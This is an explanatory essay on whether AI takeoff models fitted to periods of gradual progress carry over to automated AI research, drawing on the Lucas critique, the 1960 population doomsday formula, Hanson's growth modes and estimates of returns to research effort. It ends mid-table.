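# Reasoning about AI takeoff from models of gradual progress: what carries over and what does not

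## What is a takeoff model, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff model is an attempt to predict how long that period would last and how progress would unfold during it. Most such models are short systems of equations that relate the pace of AI progress to its inputs, chiefly the number of researchers and the computing power ("compute") they can use. Economists devised the equations for whole economies, which grow by a few percent a year. Modellers have since set the numbers in them using data from years when humans did the AI research and progress was fairly steady, neither of which would be true during a takeoff.

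Before there were equations for the idea, the statistician I. J. Good put it forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and Good thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

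Good's date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it because it doesn't include a rate of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with one AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Each round might bring more or less improvement than the one before, and might take a day or a decade. The speed of self-improvement was a central point of dispute when the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Takeoff models are attempts to specify that speed.

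### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by this loop. It is "software-driven" if it happens without faster growth in computing hardware. The software route gets most of the attention because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

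The loop matters because the workforce would be so large. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI alone can generate in a day, something like 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a research task that would take a person a working day. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) The result is about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI of expert ability would cost about as much to run as present systems do. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. After full automation, when AI can do all the work of AI research without people, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United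 States took seven decades to grow that much.

Loops of this kind already exist, since better chips have long run better software for designing chips. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats this as a reason for scepticism, because positive feedback is common in the world and very rarely moves fast enough, or far enough, to dominate it. Chan and colleagues answer that AI could take over a growing share of the work of producing its successor, perhaps all of it, which chip-design tools never did. That is a good reason to expect a stronger loop than usual, but it doesn't prove that the loop is strong enough, because other things push the opposite way: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs take time. Which side wins depends on the sizes of these effects, which verbal argument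 can't settle.

### Fast, accelerating, discontinuous

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by "fast". Speed is the amount of progress in a given period of calendar time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a claim about speed when it describes a century of technological progress in a few years. Progress accelerates when its growth rate rises, so that each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. It is discontinuous when it jumps far above its earlier trend in a single step. AI Impacts measures the size of such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. By that measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

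Any of these can occur without the others. If AI progressed at a constant ten times its old pace for five years, it would make fifty years of progress without accelerating during that time. A technology whose doubling time shrank from forty years to thirty-five and then to thirty would be accelerating but still slow. A single release worth five years of progress, followed by a return to the old pace, would be a discontinuity without sustained fast progress or acceleration. Large discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology that each brought more than a century's progress at once on at least one interesting measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases.

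Good's loop, taken strictly, produces acceleration. AI Impacts grants that each step is only somewhat faster than the one before, but if the steps quicken soon enough, the result would look much like a jump from outside. The usual vocabulary obscures how fast gradual progress can be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before AI that is incredibly powerful. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines continuous progress this way and adds that the gap between the two need not be years. Christiano's view was called "slow takeoff". The 2024 post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to the term because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps to build AI throughout, while in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the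 end.

A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, presents continuity as a help in judging whether present trends will extrapolate. It does help, but only up to a point, and it doesn't make forecasting safe. A research workforce could grow smoothly from thousands to millions and still end up far outside the range in which anyone has measured what researchers add.

### What "simulation" covers

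Several quite different activities are called simulating a takeoff. The most common is solving growth equations forward in time, usually many times with different parameter values. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* draws each uncertain parameter from a probability distribution, runs the model, and counts how often several years of progress happen in one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does something similar with a larger model in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025). Its runs range from a takeoff lasting a few months to an explosion that fizzles out until more compute is available.

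Formal race models are also mathematical, but they model how rival developers behave. Each developer chooses how much caution to give up for speed, and the modeller works out what each will do given what the others do. In war games, people play the roles of governments and companies and make the choices themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries run war games specifically about an intelligence explosion. Small experiments can also study research itself. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers.

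All of these draw on the present. The equations need parameters, the race models need assumptions about what developers want, war game players bring habits of judgement from ordinary politics, and experiments use the researchers and scale available today.

### How a model fails when the regime changes

A regime is a period in which the same causes govern progress in the same way, so one equation with fixed parameters describes that progress. A parameter, an equation or an intuition carries over if people learned it in one regime and it stays correct in another. Failures to carry over come in three kinds, and each kind needs a different repair.

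In the mildest case, the equation stays sound but a parameter takes a new value. In the standard model, the returns to research effort determine whether progress speeds up or slows after full automation. Modellers estimate these returns from years in which compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains credited to software may have needed the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If compute were fixed or growing slowly, the same equation might hold with lower returns to research effort.

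A constraint that never mattered before may also start to limit growth. Ord's example is the logistic curve, in which a quantity *A* grows at the rate *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling and the second term represents crowding. Crowding is in the equation from the start, but while *A* is one percent of *K* it reduces growth by only one percent, so a plain exponential fits well. At half of *K* it reduces growth by half, and at *K* growth stops. In AI research, the likely constraints are problems that people or machines must solve in sequence and the limited speed of hardware. Ho and Whitfill observe that the standard model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so suddenly adding a huge number of them produces almost infinite progress almost immediately. They object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not achieve this in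 five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

The third failure is the hardest to fix, because the equation itself no longer describes the process. Most models represent better AI as more researchers. Ho and Whitfill doubt that this captures what people mean by an intelligence explosion, in which AIs become smarter as well as more numerous. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. If one outstanding mind can do what no number of mediocre ones can, then no parameter value will make the number of researchers the right variable. Good saw this difficulty at the start, writing of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

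An invented example shows how little warning the data may give. Suppose the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers up to 10,000, then stays flat because there is no further work to divide. Suppose also that every observation comes from years with 100 to 5,000 researchers. A square-root law with no upper limit will fit those years perfectly. The table gives the pace in multiples of the pace at 5,000 researchers.

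| Researchers | Unlimited square-root law | True pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 1.4 |

At 500,000 researchers the law predicts a tenfold speed-up, since the workforce is a hundred times larger and the square root of 100 is 10. The true speed-up is the square root of 2, about 1.4. The forecast is about seven times the true figure, even though the analyst was not careless. More data from the same years would have made the estimate of the exponent more precise and reduced the reported margin of error, but the forecast would still have been wrong. 500,000 is also small compared with the millions that Chan and colleagues have in mind.

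In this example a constraint binds late, but small changes make it an example of a changed parameter instead. If the pace keeps rising beyond 10,000 researchers, but with the fourth root of their number, the speed-up at 500,000 is about 3.8. If it rises with the three-quarter power, perhaps because AI researchers at that scale share what they learn better than people do, the speed-up is about 27. The observations from 100 to 5,000 are identical in every version. The example therefore doesn't support expecting a slow takeoff, because a model that fails to carry over can either overestimate or underestimate the speed-up.

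### The case for extrapolating anyway

A modeller can fairly answer that this objection would count against any forecast, since every forecast extrapolates and a ceiling just beyond the data is conceivable in any field. People who refuse to model a takeoff still have expectations about it, based on intuition that also formed during the gradual period and that nobody can inspect. The AI Futures Project argues along these lines. It admits that many of its parameters are guesses, but a written model lets others see and dispute them. The project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone.

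Its revisions are evidence for both sides. Between April and December 2025 the group pushed back its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more because of improvements to the model than because of new data. One can take this as a success, since the group could find and fix a weakness that would have stayed hidden in a hunch. One can also conclude that the answer depends heavily on the model's structure, since reworking that structure moved the date by years.

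Hanson offered a rule for such situations in his December 2008 post *Test Near, Apply Far*. MinibearRex (2012) summarises it as avoiding new abstractions that deal only with distant things, and making sure that the ones in use are useful for nearby things. The rule favours the economists' equations over theories invented for the purpose. It is a sensible filter, but the unlimited square-root law would pass every test available to an analyst who had never seen more than 5,000 researchers.

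Ord's standard for a model is less demanding. A model may have a limited domain, and a curve that fits for only a short time could still cover an enormous range of capability if progress is fast enough. That standard seems right, and it makes the question where the domain ends. The forecasters themselves are cautious about this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls its model the best available and has relied on it over personal intuition about when coding will be automated, but trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on the dates leading up to takeoff.

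## When does a number measured in one period hold in another?

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models to compare policies. A modeller would estimate equations from past data, then use them to predict the effect of a proposed tax or rate of money growth. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, even though the same models forecast the next few quarters well.

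The models calculated next year's economy from this year's, using current policy and a set of fixed parameters that summarised how people spend, invest and set prices. But these decisions depend partly on what people expect, and a lasting change of policy changes their expectations. People then decide differently, so the parameters change too. A modeller who changes the policy but keeps the parameters fixed leaves out this response.

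### Lucas's critique

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be higher when inflation is higher. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. A higher price might mean stronger demand for their product, in which case extra work pays, or it might only reflect general inflation, in which case it doesn't. Sellers make their best guess, and the result is roughly

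output above normal = *s* × *w* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Here *s* is how much more sellers produce when they believe their own price has risen relative to other prices. It depends on tastes and technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and Lucas expected it to be reasonably stable. The other parameter, *w*, is the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers attribute to their own market. It depends on how erratic the general price level is, and therefore on policy.

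Suppose that *s* × *w* is 0.5 and that people have come to expect inflation of 2 percent. An economist who plots output against inflation will find that the points fit a straight line well, with output above normal by (0.5 × inflation − 1) percent. Once people expect 6 percent inflation, it no longer raises output, although the line implies that it would keep output 2 percent above normal indefinitely. If the policy that raises inflation to 6 percent also makes general prices more erratic, *w* falls as well. When general prices and relative prices vary equally, *w* is one half, and if the swings in general prices then double in size, it drops to one fifth. Only *s* carries over to the new policy, but the economist measured only its product with *w*.

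Such errors can be large. Standard estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if firms instead expected the credit to be off for about five years and on for one, it would raise their desired capital about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted.

The Lucas critique is a reason to think parameters might move, but it doesn't show that any particular one has moved far. Keynesian economists later looked for such shifts in the 1970s, and generally attributed that decade's combined inflation and unemployment to other causes. Lucas also didn't think prediction was hopeless. If a policy follows a rule that people understand, an economist can try to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, though this is much harder when the policy is new.

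Economists usually take from Lucas the advice to base models on the tastes and technology that underlie behaviour. That advice helps less with AI. Companies would certainly respond to automated research by reallocating compute and people, which is the kind of response Lucas had in mind. But automation would also change the technology of research itself, so a modeller can't assume that technology will stay fixed.

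### Saying which mechanisms differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a more general theory from computer science of when a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be calculated for another in which nobody has run the experiment. They call this property transportability. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, then marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is a claim that it works the same way in both populations.

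Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 10 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are young, it helps 16 percent overall. If only 40 percent of New Yorkers are young, the figure there should be 22 percent. The overall result doesn't carry over, but the result within each age group does, and the analyst can recompute the total from New York's ages. In symbols, with *x* the treatment, *y* the outcome, *z* the age group and an asterisk for New York,

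*P\**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P\**(*z*),

where the sum runs over age groups and "do" means that the experimenter sets *x* instead of merely observing it.

This works only if age is what differs. In a variant of the example by Pearl and Bareinboim, the researchers record language skill, which depends on age, but not age itself. Skill levels differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies without correction if that is because New Yorkers learn languages earlier in life, but it needs correction if it is because they are older. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know something about the cause of the difference. If every mechanism might differ, nothing carries over and the analyst must start again in New York.

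Two conditions in this theory are hard to meet for an AI takeoff. First, the formula requires some observations from the target population, such as the ages of people in New York, and nobody can observe a takeoff in advance. Estimates of how many AI researchers the available compute could run can partly substitute for those observations. Second, the formula requires results for every group that matters in the target. If a trial has no patients over eighty, reweighting its results can't give a figure for that age group. Similarly, there are no measurements of the effect of adding researchers when there are already millions of them.

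Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers find it safer to list threats to a generalisation than to state the assumptions that would permit it. Listing threats looks prudent and avoids exposing an assumption to attack. Takeoff debates have the same bias. People can say "the future may be different", which is nearly always true, without identifying which mechanism will differ.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

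The best-documented failure of this kind concerns a growth equation much like the ones in takeoff models. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of crowding itself out. Their best fit was

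*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve is very nearly a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When *t* reaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the denominator is zero and the population infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, noted a month before the date that the world population remained finite, and the day has since passed without incident.

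For the start of 2020, the bracket is 6.87. Raised to the power 0.99, that is 6.74, so the formula gives a population of 26.6 billion. The actual population was about 7.8 billion. The table compares the formula with later estimates. Those up to 1300 come from the list in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999), and the rest are rounded modern figures.

| Year | 1960 formula | Later estimate |
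|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1300 | 263 million | 360 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula did well for three decades after publication. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday date. Within ten years, population was well below the prediction.

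The three researchers had reasons for confidence. Their curve missed their data by only about 7 percent on average. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates were converging, and the remaining extrapolation was only about 4 percent of the period already covered. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. But even with the latest date in that range and the other constants unchanged, the curve gives almost 15 billion people for 2020. The margin allowed for error in fitting the curve but not for the possibility that the curve would stop applying.

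AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits similar curves to separate periods of economic history, and the curves reach infinity at different dates. The curve for the years 0 to 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, the curve for 500 to 1000 at about 2100, and the curve for 1300 to 1950 in the late twentieth century. These dates should agree more closely if a single law with fixed parameters governed the whole period, although poor data for the early centuries would also spread them out.

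The trend ended because births fell. Worldwide, births per woman dropped from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). One leading explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The 1960 paper had discussed cutting families to a little over two children, but said governments would have to bring this about through a deliberate control mechanism.

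### Why the curve had fitted for so long

A formula that works for two thousand years probably reflects something real. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it by combining two older ideas. One is that technology is "nonrival", meaning any number of people can use an invention at once, so more people produce more ideas for everybody. The other is Malthus's argument that population grows until people are back near subsistence, so technology limits the size of the population.

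In a simple version, income per person is *A*/*P*^*c*, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population and *c* measures how quickly crowding on limited land reduces income. If births and deaths keep income at subsistence, *P*^*c* must rise in proportion to *A*, so population grows at 1/*c* times the growth rate of technology. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to *P*. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which is almost exactly the 1960 hyperbola.

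Kremer also tested this by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that began with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than another good fit to the world total, because it bears on the mechanism. But it mainly supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, and the relationship that stopped holding was that higher incomes lead to more children. That relationship held in all societies near subsistence, so adding more of them to the sample would never have shown that it could fail.

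The failure is therefore evidence against one link in the loop, and accelerating growth could return if something replaced that link. Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation, reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, as it might with advanced AI. More capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital, without people needing to have more children. Li and colleagues note that the equation in current models of automated AI research has the same hyperbolic form, with software in place of population.

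Roodman fitted a more careful version, which allows for random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for output to become infinite was 2047, and its probability that growth never explodes was about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability is too low to take at face value, because it reflects uncertainty about the shocks and assumes that the equation keeps holding. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, though, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. This is a fair point, because simple theory easily explains accelerating growth but explains constant growth only by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate.

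### Hanson's growth modes

If regimes change, one might study the changes themselves. Hanson (1998) does this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* for two million years of estimated world output. He models growth as a series of modes, each growing at its own steady rate until a faster one takes over. His preferred model has three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier reference point. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the same history could come from continuous acceleration or from new modes emerging.

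| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

The speed-ups are similar. Dividing 6.3 years by each of them gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This forecast allows the growth rate to change between modes, but it assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the earlier ones, so we still have to ask whether a number measured in the past will hold in the next period.

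The rule would have predicted industry's doubling time fairly well. Dividing farming's 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives 3.7 or 6 years, compared with 6.3 in the table. But nobody has observed world output doubling in 6.3 years. Hanson put the doubling time around 2000 at about 15 years and inferred the lower figure by treating the industrial transition as unfinished. Roodman reports that output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, so the expected speed-up had not happened by then.

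The forecast also depends heavily on how the modes combine. Hanson's other model adds four exponentials together, including an intermediate mode that doubles every 58 years. It fits the two million years of data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. Its possible doubling times for the next mode range from 0.05 years (about eighteen days) to 4 years.

So few past jumps give little support for a forecast of the next one. If each speed-up is an independent draw from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard calculation from the two jumps between economic modes gives a 95 percent range for the next one that runs from no speed-up at all to about 39,000-fold. Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between about 50-fold and 650-fold. Nearly all of the precision therefore comes from a jump that Hanson concedes isn't directly comparable,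 since brain size is not economic output.

The predicted dates are no more reliable. Hanson's preferred model puts the next transition at 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what one assumes the growth modes have in common. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model estimated industry's doubling time very well, at 6.4 years, but it had industry's dominance starting in 2060 instead of 2020, and it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century when the true figure was 37-fold. Even this was a fairly easy test, because the industrial transition was well under way by 1900. Hanson's pattern is a good reason not to dismiss a much faster mode as unprecedented, but it is poor evidence for how fast that mode would be or when it would start.

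### How often technologies jump

Individual technologies offer many more cases than whole economies. The ten century-sized jumps in the AI Impacts survey show that large jumps happen, but calculating a base rate also requires knowing how many trends could have produced a jump and for how long. If the ten came from 100 trends, each followed for a century, the rate would be one jump per trend every 1,000 years. If 1,000 trends were equally eligible for inclusion, each over a century, the rate would be one every 10,000 years.

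Such a rate is also hard to apply to AI because it counts jumps in years of progress, and a year of progress is larger on some trends than on others. On a trend that improves by 1 percent a year, a century of progress is only a 2.7-fold improvement, which one good invention might deliver. On a trend that doubles every year, it is a factor of about 10³⁰. Century-sized jumps should therefore be far rarer in a fast-moving field, even if its inventions are just as dramatic. A low historical rate is some reason to doubt that AI will leap a hundred years ahead of its own trend overnight, but it is little evidence about whether AI could improve tenfold in a single step.

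### A test for each parameter

These cases suggest asking what process produces each number in a takeoff model and whether automation changes that process. The exponent in the 1960 formula came from people having ideas and parents having children. Rising incomes transformed childbearing but did not change how people had ideas. An analyst in 1960 could have found some evidence of this, because population growth in the United States, then among the richest countries, had been falling for more than a century, apart from the baby boom.

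The time a factory needs to make a chip depends on physical processes and equipment. Automating software research would not change these directly, so today's estimate should hold at least through the early part of a software-driven takeoff. How much researchers duplicate one another's work depends on how they communicate, how they choose projects and how much they keep secret. Automation replaces them with copies of a model that may share everything they learn, or may all have the same idea at once, so today's figure could be too high or too low. How quickly good ideas become harder to find depends both on the problems and on who is looking, so an estimate of it may carry over only in part.

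A parameter that passes can still fail outside the range anyone has measured, as the invented law for 5,000 researchers did. When one fails, the modeller should widen its range of possible values in the direction the new producer would probably shift it, or look for places where the change has come early. For population, those places were the rich countries, and for AI they are the research teams that have already handed much of their work to machines.

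## How do the standard models use past research data to predict progress after full automation?

The standard calculation of what happens after full automation uses two numbers, which measure how much progress speeds up when more researchers work on a problem and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, progress accelerates, and otherwise it slows down.

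The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues applied it in 2020 to particular technologies, including computer hardware and farming. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson then applied it to automated AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

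### The idea production function

Let *A* be software quality, which modellers usually measure as efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. Let *E* be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that depends only on the units, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Economists call this an idea production function. Dividing both sides by *A* makes it easier to read:

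growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes it improve only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The other parameter, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, the same number of researchers achieve half the growth rate once *A* has doubled.

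When β is above zero, steady progress needs a growing workforce. The top of the fraction grows at λ times the growth rate of labour, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of software. The two must be equal for progress to stay steady, so

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research labour.

Bloom and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the workforce when both grow at steady rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate it for the American economy in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent. The ratio is 0.27, so research effort had to grow almost four times as fast as productivity.

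### Putting AI in place of the researchers

While people do the research, the size of *E* depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on *A*, because software that runs an AI twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The modeller therefore sets *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. In every case, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

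Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months with one, two and then four AIs at work, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

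Forethought expects *r* to fall below 1 eventually as software nears physical limits, but sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first AI that can automate research.

### How Ho and Whitfill estimated *r*

Since *r* is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can try to estimate it before any AI automates research. Ho and Whitfill tried this for three subfields of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used published rates of efficiency improvement for output. For labour, they counted the people who wrote papers listed in OpenAlex, a public database of research, selecting papers by subject label. Papers on language models, for instance, had to carry the labels for both natural language processing and deep learning.

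This gave Ho and Whitfill only one average rate of software progress for each subfield. The equation has three unknowns, including a constant for the units, and Erdil and colleagues show that estimating all three takes at least four measurements of *A*. Ho and Whitfill therefore used a Bayesian method from that work, which starts with a very wide range of possible values and narrows it using the available data. Erdil and colleagues started with a range of 0.03 to 37 for *r*.

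Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent intervals are wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. All three were calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct and that counting authors is a good way to measure labour.

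The earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues show how much *r* varies between fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Chess software | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
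| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Chess has the best data of any software field in the table. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. The full series gave an *r* of 0.83. Dividing the average growth rates, 55 percent a year for software by 23 percent for testing, would have given 2.4. That method is exact only when inputs and outputs both grow steadily, and they did not over this period. Chess programs differ too much from language models for this result to be strong evidence that *r* is below 1 in AI research. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason to distrust estimates that start from one average growth rate, which are the only estimates available for the fields that matter most.

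### Tenfold in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The following doublings take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself that many times is about 10. Adding up the first nine doublings gives

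4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The pace takes more than nine months to double, then rises another fivefold in under eight months. If the equation held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months.

Now suppose λ is 0.91 and everything else stays the same. The returns to research effort are then 0.9, which is within two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals but below the interval for language models. Since β exceeds λ by 0.10, each doubling takes 2^0.10 times as long as the last, or about 7 percent longer. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.8 months, 5.2 months and so on, so there is no explosion.

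Even so, progress would continue, and it would slow only gradually. The pace would take ten doublings, or a little over five years, to fall by half, and by then software would be about a thousand times better than at the start. If *r* is slightly below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but software can still improve a great deal at close to the initial pace.

That initial pace could also be much faster than today's. Chan and colleagues begin with the present doubling time, so their 17 months leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand people. Forethought's rough guess is that the jump would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. But in the equation itself, with λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the growth rate by about 16,000, so software would double every 12 minutes. That is implausible, which suggests that λ can't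 stay at 1.40 across such a large increase in the workforce.

### Why the same *r* can give very different speeds

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, and the difference between them determines how quickly. The ratio is much easier to estimate from past data. If software and labour both grow at steady exponential rates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.14 and 0.101, because the ratio is the same and a different constant makes up for the smaller exponents. After full automation, however, the pace of progress would take more than twelve years to increase tenfold with the smaller pair, compared with 17 months with the larger pair from the same start.

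Real data can be close to steady, though never perfectly so. In the American data, productivity takes the place of software, and its correlation with research labour is 0.974 on a logarithmic scale. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of observations are therefore only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. They could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that research labour, as measured, has no effect on productivity.

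The estimates for AI are no better. For computer vision, the same work gives a 90 percent range for λ of 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill describe a λ above 1 as unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. They hope that the ratio is still usable even though the separate exponents are not. That hope is reasonable for deciding whether *r* is above or below 1, but calculating the figure of 17 months also requires the separate exponents.

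Other modellers have chosen very different exponents. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an *r* of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues but sets λ at 0.4, which makes β 0.32. With these values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 95 percent as long as the last, and progress takes more than six years to become ten times faster.

| Case | λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace after 17 months | Software quality after 17 months |
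|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | about 10 times the start | over 300 times the start |
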